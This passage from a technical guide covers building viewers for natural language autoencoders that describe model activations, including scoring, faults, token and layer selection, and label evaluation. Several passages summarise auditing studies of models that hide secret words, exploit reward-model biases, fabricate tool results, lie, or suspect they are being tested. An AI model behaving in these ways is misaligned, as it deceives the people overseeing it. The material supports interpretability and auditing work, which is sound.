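Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting the constant α, the injection scale, to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, measured over a large body of text. This makes the inserted vector much longer than a typical token embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, though they haven't studied the mechanism carefully.

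The rule of thumb came from short training runs at different scales. At each scale, the researchers trained one verbalizer on activations paired with the correct texts and another on activations paired with random texts. A verbalizer that can read the vector should learn the correct pairs more easily, so they chose the scale with the largest gap in final loss between the two. They also found informally that a learned affine map worked slightly better than a fixed constant, and they weakly recommend using one for new NLAs.

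Someone using an existing NLA should keep the scale it was trained with, because the verbalizer is sensitive to it. Scales vary widely. For example, anicka uses 150 in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-av*, AlexWortega uses 45.25 and andyx10 uses 1.01. Software should read the scale, placeholder token and prompt from `nla_meta.yaml`, a small configuration file that normally comes with each NLA.

The rescaled vector replaces the embedding of the placeholder token in the verbalizer's prompt. For the Qwen models, the placeholder is usually a rare Korean character with token number 149705. AlexWortega's code also checks that the tokens on either side match the expected ones, which catches a prompt that was retyped or tokenized differently.

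Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample at temperature 1, drawing each token according to the verbalizer's own probabilities, so a second run gives a different description. The example code from anicka, AlexWortega and andyx10 always picks the most probable token. This makes debugging easier because the output doesn't change between runs, but it hides how much the descriptions vary. A viewer should store several samples for each activation, perhaps three to five, each with a separate random seed.

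The limit on description length also needs checking. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens per description, while anicka's example code stops at 120 and andyx10's at 32. In NLAs that describe the snippet's final token in the last paragraph, too low a limit cuts off the paragraph that contributes most to the reconstruction.

### Scoring each description

The software places the description in the reconstructor's prompt, this time without a chat template, takes the output at the last token as the reconstruction, and compares it with the original activation. AlexWortega rescales both vectors to length √d, where d is the number of entries in each, and averages the squared difference over the entries. The factors of d cancel, so the error is 2(1 − cos), which equals the squared distance between the vectors when scaled to length one.

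FVE is an average over many activations, so a viewer needs a version of it for a single description. The simplest choice is

item score = 1 − 2(1 − cos) / B

where B is the average error from guessing the mean activation on a fixed reference corpus. AlexWortega's B is 0.78. With the same B for every item, the item scores over the reference corpus average to its FVE. Dividing each error by that activation's own distance from the mean would give a different average. It's worth storing the cosine too, so that anyone can recompute the score with another B.

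### What to store

A record should contain everything someone would need to regenerate the description or to explain why they couldn't. The verbalizer's short name is not enough. The verbalizer from *Exploring generalization in NLA's*, a LessWrong post about reproducing the method, has the same name as Anthropic's, `nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av`, so only the account name distinguishes them. The post's verbalizer cost about $25 to train, according to the copy of its model card on FriendliAI, a service that runs models for other people.

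The target model needs its own field because it may not be the model that the NLA trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. Numerical precision also matters, because rounding can change a sampled description even when the seed is the same. Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8* stores most of the verbalizer's weights in 8 bits, and its example server settings also use an 8-bit target and a 4-bit reconstructor.

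The following record is invented, including its descriptions and scores.

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Record | ferry-0008 |
| Snippet | The ferry was cancelled again, so we drove to the next port. |
| Template | None (plain text) |
| Token index, counting from 0 | 8 |
| Token string | " drove" |
| Target model | Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revision a1, 16-bit |
| Layer | 20, counting from 0; `hidden_states[21]` |
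| Activation | File ferry.parquet, row 8; original length 131.0 |
| Verbalizer | kitft/nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av, revision b2, 16-bit |
| Reconstructor | kitft/nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-ar, revision c3, 16-bit |
| Sampling | Injection scale 150; temperature 1; limit 300 tokens |
| Baseline error B | 0.72, from reference corpus web-chat-1 |
| Description 1, seed 101 | "Travel account of a disrupted journey. A cancelled ferry has forced a change of plan. Final word 'drove' leads to a destination." |
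| Scores for description 1 | Cosine 0.90; item score 0.72 |
| Description 2, seed 102 | "Informal travel diary. A cancelled flight has forced a change of plan. Final word 'drove' leads to a destination." |
| Scores for description 2 | Cosine 0.89; item score 0.69 |
| Description 3, seed 103 | "Complaint about public transport. Snow has closed the railway. Final word 'drove' leads to a place name." |
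| Scores for description 3 | Cosine 0.88; item score 0.67 |
| Description 1 scored against another snippet's activation | Cosine 0.37; item score −0.75 |

Keeping only the highest-scoring description would hide the disagreement about whether the travellers had lost a ferry, a flight or a train.

### Released code, models and services

Anthropic released its training and inference code in the GitHub repository `kitft/natural_language_autoencoders`. The inference script reads saved activations from a file and sends them to a verbalizer running on SGLang, a program for serving language models. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, but the trained NLAs inherit the licences of their base models, which may be more restrictive for Gemma and Llama.

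Hugging Face hosts four trained pairs:

| Target model | Layer | Verbalizer parameters | Reconstructor parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 8 billion | 5 billion |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 12 billion | 8 billion |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 27 billion | 19 billion |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 71 billion | 47 billion |

The Qwen pair is the easiest to start with. At 16 bits per weight, the target, verbalizer and reconstructor together need about 42 GB of memory, which fits on a single large GPU.

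Neuronpedia runs the two largest NLAs for people who don't want to host the models themselves. Lin and Chanin announced its API and an example notebook in May 2026. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, or at most 1,920 descriptions an hour. The service is enough for a prototype, but its users depend on Neuronpedia's choice of model version and precision.

Neuronpedia has since released the software that runs these services. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a library that can read from and write to 34 standard points inside a model, with the same names for every architecture. This should remove some of the confusion over `hidden_states`. Lin reports throughput more than 40 times that of Transformers on one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The developers also compared the library's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models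 and found that several tools returned incorrect values, so a pipeline can extract the wrong activation even when its author has made no mistake.

Other people have trained NLAs for more models. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* covers Gemma 4, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists an NLA with 1.5 billion parameters in its news for July 2026. anicka's verbalizer handles all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, because its prompt gives the layer's depth as a percentage. Its average centred cosine over six layers is 0.51, ranging from 0.38 at layer 10 to 0.62 at layer 20. anicka trained it on text filtered for safety and warns that it will describe harmful or manipulative content less well, which is a serious drawback for auditing.

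The smallest NLAs are mainly useful for testing code. When andyx10 asked the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen for the capital of the country containing Dallas, the description at the word "country" mentioned Japan and Tokyo.

### Faults and their symptoms

Reproducing a published score is one way to test a finished pipeline, but published scores for the same NLA can differ. Hugging Face lists Anthropic's Qwen verbalizer with an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, while AlexWortega cites about 0.375 for the same NLA without explaining the difference. Someone who measures 0.4 can't tell from these figures whether their pipeline is broken.

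**The token index is off by one**, often because the tokenizer has added a special token at the start of the text and the viewer hasn't counted it. Each token is then shown with its neighbour's description. In NLAs whose descriptions end by discussing the final token, the reader would click on "drove" and see a last paragraph about "we". The error doesn't lower the score, because the software compares the reconstruction with the same misplaced activation. A list of unrelated words, such as "violin glacier passport", makes a good test snippet, since each word should appear in its own description.

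**The template is wrong.** The score can miss this too, since it measures how well the NLA recovers the activation, even one from a badly formatted conversation. The descriptions may mention a web page or a transcript where they should mention an assistant answering a user. A common mistake is to apply the template and then let the tokenizer add its own special tokens, so that the start token appears twice. In anicka's code, `add_special_tokens=False` prevents this in the verbalizer's prompt. The best check is to print every token, including the special ones, which Neuronpedia's online demonstration can also show. Another check is to let the target model continue from the same tokens. If it doesn't answer normally, the template is probably wrong.

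**The scale is wrong.** In what anicka calls "the part everyone gets wrong", users should rescale the activation to length 150, not multiply it by 150. Multiplying would give an activation of length 120 a length of 18,000 in the prompt. If Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are right about why long vectors work, the early layers alter a vector that is too short before later layers can use it. The likely symptom is generic descriptions that hardly change from token to token, and printing the length of the inserted vector shows whether the scale is wrong. If the scoring code rescales only one of the two vectors before comparing them, the descriptions look normal but the scores can be far below zero.

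An activation from the wrong layer can still produce a sensible description and a respectable score, which makes the mistake hard to notice. *Exploring generalization in NLA's* tested a layer-20 verbalizer on activations from all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 texts. From layer 10 to layer 25, the average cosine stayed above 0.50 and FVE stayed positive. The paper concludes that a few verbalizers could cover a whole model, which would save a lot of training. The scores did peak at layer 20, so running the pipeline on several neighbouring layers should reveal whether the activation came from the wrong one.

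Anthropic's instructions call for turning off SGLang's radix cache, which saves time by reusing computation for prompts that begin with the same tokens. The verbalizer's prompts all contain the same tokens and differ only in the inserted vector, so the cache could presumably return results computed for another activation. Unrelated tokens would then get descriptions on the same subject.

Repetitive descriptions can also come from the NLA itself, in which case fixing the pipeline would not help. In several of AlexWortega's reinforcement learning runs, the verbalizer collapsed into stock openings such as "Immediate semantic expectations" while the FVE went up.

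### Control inputs

Swapping activations between snippets is the most informative control. One way to do this is to insert snippet B's activation while the viewer displays snippet A. The description should then be about B. If it is still about A, the verbalizer is getting information from somewhere other than the vector, perhaps from a cache or a prompt that mistakenly includes snippet A.

The other option is to keep A's description and score it against B's activation, which requires no new text. *Qwen2.5-7B NLA Affect AR*, a community reconstructor, reached an FVE of 0.34 on 200 held-out texts when each text was paired with its own activation, and −0.78 after shuffling. The average cosine was 0.76 for the correct pairs and, calculated from the FVE, about 0.36 for the shuffled ones. A cosine of 0.36 in this setting therefore reflects only what unrelated activations have in common.

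The strongly negative shuffled score is a good sign. Two unrelated activations are, on average, twice as far apart in squared distance as one activation is from the mean, so a perfect reconstructor would have a shuffled FVE of about −1. If the shuffled and matched scores are close, the descriptions contain little information about their own snippets. Swapping descriptions within a genre makes the test harder, because when they are swapped across genres, a description that only identifies a text as Python code will easily beat one taken from a novel.

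A random vector is a much easier baseline to beat. The software fills a vector with random numbers from a normal distribution, rescales it to length α and generates a description as usual. In *Exploring generalization in NLA's*, descriptions of real activations scored better than descriptions of noise at every layer, but at layers 0, 1 and 27 they did no better than shuffled descriptions. Beating noise may only show that the NLA has learned roughly what activations look like. The descriptions of noise are still worth reading because they show what the verbalizer writes when it has nothing meaningful to describe.

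The mean activation exposes the verbalizer's habits in a different way. The software averages the length-one activations over the reference corpus to get μ, rescales the result to length α and inserts it. A claim that appears in this description and in many ordinary ones is probably a default, so it deserves little weight. When scored against real activations, the mean should not be expected to reach exactly 0. If the reconstructor recovers the mean's direction perfectly but its output has length one, the average score is

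−(1 − ‖μ‖) / (1 + ‖μ‖)

For a corpus where ‖μ‖² is 0.28, roughly the value implied by the shuffled example, this is about −0.3.

A pipeline also needs a test with a known answer. For Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, a developer can send the same snippet through Neuronpedia's API and compare the descriptions it returns with those from their own pipeline. The wording will differ because of sampling and precision, but the themes and the final token should agree. Lin and Chanin also gave the Gemma verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature in place of an activation, and it sometimes produced a description that matched the feature's top snippets. They call the experiment "super unscientific", so failing to reproduce the result would not be good evidence of a fault in the pipeline.

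## Choosing which snippets, tokens and layers to inspect

The pipeline can describe any token in any text, but describing every token takes a lot of compute. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so a transcript with 10,000 positions needs about 5 million generated tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly 10,000 positions, and many transcripts in production audits are longer. The released open NLAs need less compute. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 130 tokens per description, which would reduce the total for the same transcript to 1.3 million.

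In May 2026, Lin and Chanin announced a default limit of 1,920 descriptions an hour for Neuronpedia. At that rate, describing 10,000 positions takes about 5.2 hours, or nearly 16 hours with three samples per activation. The limit may have changed since, so it is worth checking before a large job.

Most users will therefore describe only a sample of positions, and the way they choose it determines what they can conclude.

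### What different samples can support

| Sample | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | An estimate of how often a theme appears in descriptions | Misses rare themes |
| Highest activation | A guess at what a neuron, feature or direction responds to | Ignores weaker responses and depends on the corpus |
| Lowest reconstruction score | A list of places where the NLA works badly | Needs the descriptions first |
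| Stratified by topic | Comparisons between topics, including rare ones | Needs topic labels, and weights for overall rates |
| Picked by hand | A hypothesis, or an example of something happening once | Gives no idea of frequency |

A random sample can put an upper limit on how common a theme is, even if the theme never appears in it. If none of 50 random descriptions mentions the theme, the rate of mentions is probably below 6%, because at 6% about 95% of such samples would include at least one. The rate of mentions may differ from how often the model represents the theme.

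Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups and draws a fixed number of positions from each. Suppose medical chats make up 5% of a corpus, and a theme appears in 20% of their descriptions but only 1% of the others. A random sample of 200 positions would include about ten from medical chats, too few to estimate the theme's rate there reliably. Drawing 100 from each group solves that, but a simple average of the two rates would give 10.5%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the corpus gives the true overall rate of 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2%.

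Low reconstruction scores can help someone decide where to sample more descriptions or which existing ones to distrust. Selecting tokens by these scores doesn't save money, because the verbalizer has to write a description before it can be scored. Ranking tokens within each type is more useful than ranking them all together, since spaces and punctuation tend to reconstruct badly and would fill the list of lowest scores.

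The position at the line break after "grab it" was picked by hand. One description there is enough to suggest that the model plans its rhymes, but not to show how often it does. Picking by hand is riskier when it happens after reading the descriptions. NLA descriptions contain so many false claims that someone who reads 500 of them and keeps the most striking will nearly always find one that seems worth reporting. Writing down the positions before generating any descriptions avoids this.

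### Top examples from a single corpus

People usually label neurons and SAE features by looking at the snippets that activate them most, but this can mislead even when the pattern looks obvious. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and examined those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer. In one corpus, the top sentences seemed to be about song titles. In another, made up of 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Someone who used only the first corpus would have found the song-title label convincing and had no sign that it was wrong.

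The researchers attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the fact that common corpora each cover a small slice of possible English sentences. They recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

A mixed corpus reduces the risk of this illusion but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and counts how many of them contribute to each set of top examples. Every set included examples from at least two. The researchers acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

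NLA descriptions avoid this error because each one applies to a single activation, but people can still make it when they generalise from a collection of descriptions. For example, if every description that mentions a grader comes from a coding transcript, the model may represent graders mainly when it writes code, or the corpus may contain little except code.

### The odds of missing a rare signal

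If a fraction p of positions carries a signal, the chance that n random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 50, the chance that the sample includes the signal is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 draws.

Torrielli and colleagues examined a set of transcripts that mixed honest and lying replies. They found that about 1% of positions for Gemma-3-27B and 2.3% for Llama-3.3-70B produced a description relevant to lying.

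Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random response tokens per transcript to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, this method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's written reasoning did. The passages where the model wrote about being tested were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so the sample mostly missed them. A larger sample might not have fixed this completely, because even the descriptions for tokens next to those passages did not mention a test.

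Evenly spaced positions are somewhat more likely than random ones to hit a signal that occupies a single unbroken run of tokens. In a 5,000-token response, 50 evenly spaced positions are 100 tokens apart, so a run of 50 tokens has a 50% chance of containing one of them, compared with 39.5% for random draws. The advantage disappears if the signal is scattered. Even spacing can also match the period of a repeating format, such as the rows of a table, and keep landing on the same kind of token.

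### Where in a conversation to look

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether anything that takes less compute than a description can predict which positions are worth describing. They ran the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models on every token of transcripts from four datasets, producing 4.7 million descriptions. OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust contain attacks in which inserted text tries to override a model's instructions. Liars' Bench contains honest and lying replies. The fourth dataset contains transcripts from taboo models, which are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. A judge model classified each description in isolation by whether it was about the relevant threat.

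In OpenPromptInjection, positions inside the inserted text were 13 to 66 times more likely to produce a relevant description than positions outside it, depending on the model.

The researchers then compared two ways of ranking positions in advance. One uses signals from a single pass of the target model, such as its uncertainty about the next token, its attention pattern or the size of its activations. The other is a logistic regression that uses only the token's position, including whose turn it belongs to, whether it is part of the chat template, and how far into the conversation it comes. The regression ranked relevant positions above irrelevant ones more reliably than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, and it doesn't require running the target model.

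They also measured how much an auditor would lose by describing only the top 5% of positions. For OpenPromptInjection, the positions chosen by the regression gave at least one relevant description in 99.5% as many transcripts as full coverage did, compared with 76.1% for random positions. For the taboo models, the figures were 95.8% and 59.4%. The regression reached only 81.3% on Liars' Bench, because the evidence is spread through the conversation. Selection didn't help on Tensor Trust, where 68% to 86% of positions already gave relevant descriptions and random choices did just as well. An auditor who wants corroboration has to read more descriptions, since the regression's figures fell to 78.5% for OpenPromptInjection and 56.8% for the taboo models when success required three relevant descriptions.

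These results probably overstate how well the regression works. It learned from labelled descriptions of the same dataset, and each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have such labels. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 positions, so a 5% budget meant roughly 4 to 13 descriptions. The judge assessed whether the descriptions were relevant but did not check whether they were true. A practical version of this approach for a new kind of transcript would be to describe every position in a few short examples, see where the interesting descriptions occur, and concentrate on those places in the remaining transcripts.

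In seven of the ten combinations where relevant descriptions were rare, the position that the model's strongest signal ranked first never produced a relevant description in any transcript. Several of the model's signals pick out tokens where a few coordinates of the activation are enormous. These tokens, typically the first one and some delimiters, have much the same activation whatever the text is about. Sorting positions by activation size, the closest equivalent to an SAE's list of top examples, would therefore tend to put the least informative tokens first. Combining two signals changed which position ranked first and helped considerably.

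Uncertainty about the next token has a different drawback, which is that the relevant positions can have high or low uncertainty depending on the threat. An inserted instruction is fluent and predictable, so the relevant positions tend to have low uncertainty. When a model withholds a word, its uncertainty is high where the word would go. A selection rule based on one case would therefore do worse than chance on the other.

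### The start of the assistant's turn

The tokens that open the assistant's turn are a good place to start. They come after the user's whole message, so their activations can carry information about all of it, and they come just before the model produces the first word of its reply. They are also the same in every conversation, so any difference between their descriptions must come from the context or from sampling.

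Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of taboo models based on Qwen3-8B mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Descriptions at the Assistant token, which marks the start of a reply, mentioned reward-model biases even when the prompt was a generic question such as "What is your hidden goal?"

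In many open models, a turn opens with a special marker, the name of the role and a line break. These tokens are not equally useful to inspect. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared them using word analogies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They ran single words through each model, combined the activations as in king − man + woman, and counted how often the description of the result named the expected word ("queen" in this example).

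| Token | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 80% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 54% | 74% | 84% | 93% |
| Name of the role | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Line break after it | 5% | 15% | 23% | 87% |

An auditor who read only the role name would conclude that the information was gone, although it was present one token earlier. These are combined vectors, so the exact rates may differ for ordinary activations, but reading all the opening tokens requires only two extra descriptions.

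### Choosing a layer

Most NLAs train on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model, a reasonable default. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses a different method of turning activations into text, compares six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33. The verbalizer learned to read all six, but the middle-to-late layers had a mild advantage, and layer 27 gave the closest match to the reference text.

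A layer that works best on average can still be the wrong one for a particular question. For the deliberately misaligned Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one NLA just before the model's midpoint and others two-thirds of the way through. Descriptions from the earlier layer mentioned reward-model biases as a general theme and sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about them. Descriptions from the later layer never mentioned the theme, though they often mentioned individual biases, such as the model's preference for putting chocolate in recipes. An auditor with only a later NLA would have seen individual biases but not what connected them. Earlier work with SAEs also found features for the general theme near the midpoint but not later, so the later activations probably don't contain it in a readable form.

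Some information is easier to read from early layers, even with an NLA trained on a late one. The standard NLA that Bazzani and Mossing trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B recovered six of the secret words, including "snow" and "moon", more reliably from early-layer activations than from layer 24. When they added a concept to the model's activations at layer 12, it appeared in the NLA's descriptions of layers 12 and 18 more often than in those of layer 24. Trying an existing verbalizer on a few other layers is therefore a useful check that takes little work, particularly when a theme the auditor expected is missing.

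The researchers also trained a multilayer NLA, whose verbalizer receives the activations from layers 8 to 35. Its reconstructor rebuilds only layer 24, since rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. The multilayer NLA was better at recovering those six words and at reporting concepts added to early layers. On the other tests, it did about as well as the standard version or better. It didn't help with guessing a blog author's age or telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training had made no difference on those two tests either.

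Bazzani and Mossing then added a learned weighted average of the activations at all earlier positions. This made the NLA better at identifying the period a book came from and changed little else. A wider input also makes a description harder to trace to particular activations. If a single-layer, single-position NLA mentions snow, the mention came from one known vector or from the verbalizer's guesswork, whereas in the wider version it could have come from any of 28 layers or any earlier token.

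### Averaging over several positions

Another way to reduce compute is to average the activations over a window of neighbouring positions and describe the average. With windows of 16 positions, a transcript of 10,000 positions needs 625 descriptions, or about 310,000 generated tokens at 500 per description.

Whether this loses information depends on how widely the signal is spread. Suppose the signal is present at k of the w positions in a window, and the rest of each activation varies independently from one position to the next. Averaging multiplies the signal by k/w. The unrelated content partly cancels out, and its typical size shrinks by a factor of √w. The strength of the signal relative to everything else therefore changes by a factor of

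(k/w) × √w = k/√w

A window of 16 tokens cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to a quarter if the signal is at one position, and quadruples it if the signal is at all 16. For a signal that lasts 20 tokens, the ratio rises until the window is 20 tokens wide and then falls. The formula assumes that activations are independent, which is unlikely for real ones, but it roughly matches the shape of Bazzani and Mossing's results.

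Recovery of the secret word in taboo models fell steadily as the window widened, because mentions of the word are concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn. To test detection of fabrication, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without disclosing it. Activations throughout the invented passage were about equally likely to produce descriptions that indicated fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". Detection instead rose with window width until the window was longer than the invented passage, then fell.

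The researchers also trained an NLA on a mixture of single activations and averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions. With wide windows, this NLA recovered more secret words and reported more of the added concepts than one without this training. Averaging seems best for finding something that persists over a long passage. Finding nothing in a wide window is weak evidence against a plan or suspicion that appears at only one token, such as the plan to use "rabbit" at the end of the carrot line.

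### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Auditors often want to inspect a fine-tuned model when the only available NLA trained on the original. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether they can reuse it. For each of the four open models, they took 20 taboo versions and measured FVE on neutral sentences and on prompts that tried to extract the secret word. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

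shift = (average squared distance between the two models' activations) / (average squared distance of the original's activations from their mean)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activations about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another.

| Target model | Median shift on secret-word prompts | Change in FVE on secret-word prompts | Change in FVE on neutral prompts |
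|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Transfer was good except for Llama, whose reduced FVE was still comparable to that of the original Qwen model. Heavier training can change a model too much for the original NLA to be usable, as happened with Qwen2.5-Coder, which trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens of mostly code. Measuring the shift is a good first check because it takes only two runs of the target model and no descriptions. The shift doesn't fully predict the loss, since Gemma-3-27B had a large shift and lost very little.

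Torrielli and colleagues found stronger evidence than FVE alone that the descriptions still work. They used unmodified NLAs on twelve taboo models, with prompts that never contained the secret word, and the descriptions included that word at 14% to 27% of positions. At positions where the text was identical for all three taboo versions of a model, descriptions named the version's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizer can't have inferred three different words from the same text, so the information must have come from the activations.

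An auditor who has both models can also subtract the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same position and describe the difference. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a trivia quiz about mountains. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the chat template and the system message. The assistant's turn was the least informative. Activations before the user's message don't depend on what the user asks, so an auditor can read them without designing a prompt or having the fine-tuned model generate anything.

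This seems to conflict with the advice to start at the assistant's turn. One reason may be that these prompts had nothing to do with the secret. By the start of the reply, both models are about to write the same quiz, so the secret word may have little influence on either activation.

No single token position reliably revealed the secret word. The best positions were in the system message's template tokens for Qwen and Llama, in the user's template tokens for Gemma-3-27B, and at the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant" for Gemma-3-12B. For any one secret word, a given position before the user's message tended to reveal it either nearly always or never. When one position failed, another usually worked, so the researchers recommend reading several together. They also recommend comparing the descriptions with those for other fine-tuned models. The Qwen NLA, for example, mentioned "book"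 in 40% of cases where the secret was some other word, so its mentions of "book" for the model that was hiding that word were weak evidence that it had detected the secret.

Subtraction produces vectors unlike the ones the NLA trained on, but further training can help. After reinforcement learning that rewarded naming the right word, the Qwen NLA's rate of correctly naming secret words it had not trained on rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the Gemma-3-12B NLA's rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

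Broader changes in behaviour are harder to find than a single word. The researchers took three Qwen models fine-tuned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and had an agent work out from the NLA's descriptions what the training had changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers averaged 2.67. An agent that could only send both models up to five prompts averaged 1.80. Activation oracles averaged 3.18, and the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several older techniques and needs no training, averaged 3.55. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with labels such as "Blog-style article tone" and mention the subject of the advice only in passing, and the agent mistook the labels for the main finding.

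## Designing what the viewer displays

A description's opening label can mislead a person as easily as it misled that agent, so a viewer's layout can change what readers conclude from the same text. Most viewers use one of two layouts. A component page shows snippets from many texts for one neuron or sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, grouped under a single label. A transcript page shows a single text and opens a description when the reader selects a token.

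### Component pages

OpenAI's neuron viewer, which accompanied its 2023 study of GPT-2, gives each neuron a page with its label, a score for the label and the snippets that activate the neuron most. SAE dashboards kept this layout and added to it. A feature page on Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes most and plots how often the feature is active. Readers can type in their own text to see whether the feature activates, so they don't have to rely on the snippets the label was based on.

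A box for entering new text is useful because labels are often unreliable. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one GPT-2 feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "verbs related to movement or change of location", and GPT-4o mini wrote "occurrences of the word 'drift' and its variations". Typing "she walked home" would help a user decide between them. In another list of labels on Neuronpedia, one model called a Gemma feature "con" and another called it "science/tech", and both labels appear beside the same snippet about a study population. One label on that list begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS", which looks like part of the labelling instructions.

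A label depends on who wrote it and what data they used, so the page should show both. A more recent Neuronpedia page, for a feature labelled "the concept of drift", lists the labelling method, the model that wrote the label and the dataset behind the dashboard (238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each).

A page with space for only one label can also lead readers to assume that the component has only one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into small semantic parts, group them into separate meanings and refine each explanation against the neuron's responses. A page could then list each meaning with its own snippets.

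### How a label gets its score

The usual test of a label is whether someone who knows only the label can predict when the component will be active. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used it to label all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, a language model reads 10 to 20 of the top snippets and proposes a label. A second model, the simulator, receives the label and a new snippet and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a:

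r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are averages over all tokens in the test snippets. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activations, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict them.

Choi and colleagues generate 25 candidate labels per neuron and keep the one with the highest score. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. In one case, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The winning labels cost about $0.046 per neuron and averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a sample of the neurons. Displaying some of the losing labels with their scores would show the reader whether any scored nearly as well as the winner.

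A label can still score well for the wrong reason. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players competed to write labels, and OpenAI's method scored them. Players wrote more than 3,000 labels during the trial period, and over half outscored GPT-4's. But the scoring often ignored context. If a neuron's top snippets contained "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label would be "cat with a color before it", yet "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

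The choice of test snippets probably explains much of this. Choi and colleagues test each label on the 20 snippets that activate the neuron most, taken from text not used to write the labels, and on five random ones. The random snippets lower the scores of labels so broad that they fit almost anything, but they do little to separate the two cat labels, whose predictions differ only where a cat appears without a colour, as in "the cat slept". The top snippets contain no such cases, and five random snippets are unlikely to contain any. The two labels therefore score almost the same, and small errors by the simulator can put the simpler one ahead.

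A component page can show the problem by displaying near misses alongside the top snippets. For the cat neuron, near misses would be sentences with a plain "cat" or with another noun after a colour. If the neuron does not activate on "the cat slept", the reader can see that the higher-scoring label is too broad.

### Using a verbalizer to label features

In an informal trial on Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin found that an NLA's verbalizer can sometimes label an SAE feature from its direction alone. For one Gemma feature, the verbalizer's description was close to the label that Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced from snippets. A verbalizer is cheaper to run than a frontier model, and nobody has to choose snippets or write a labelling prompt.

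They also tried three ways of scoring existing labels with an NLA:

| Method | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor | The vector rebuilt from the label, and the feature's direction | Almost always very low scores |
| Verbalizer | The meaning of the verbalizer's description, and the meaning of the label | Worked acceptably |
| Verbalizer, last paragraph only | The same, using only the paragraph about the token | Worked slightly better |

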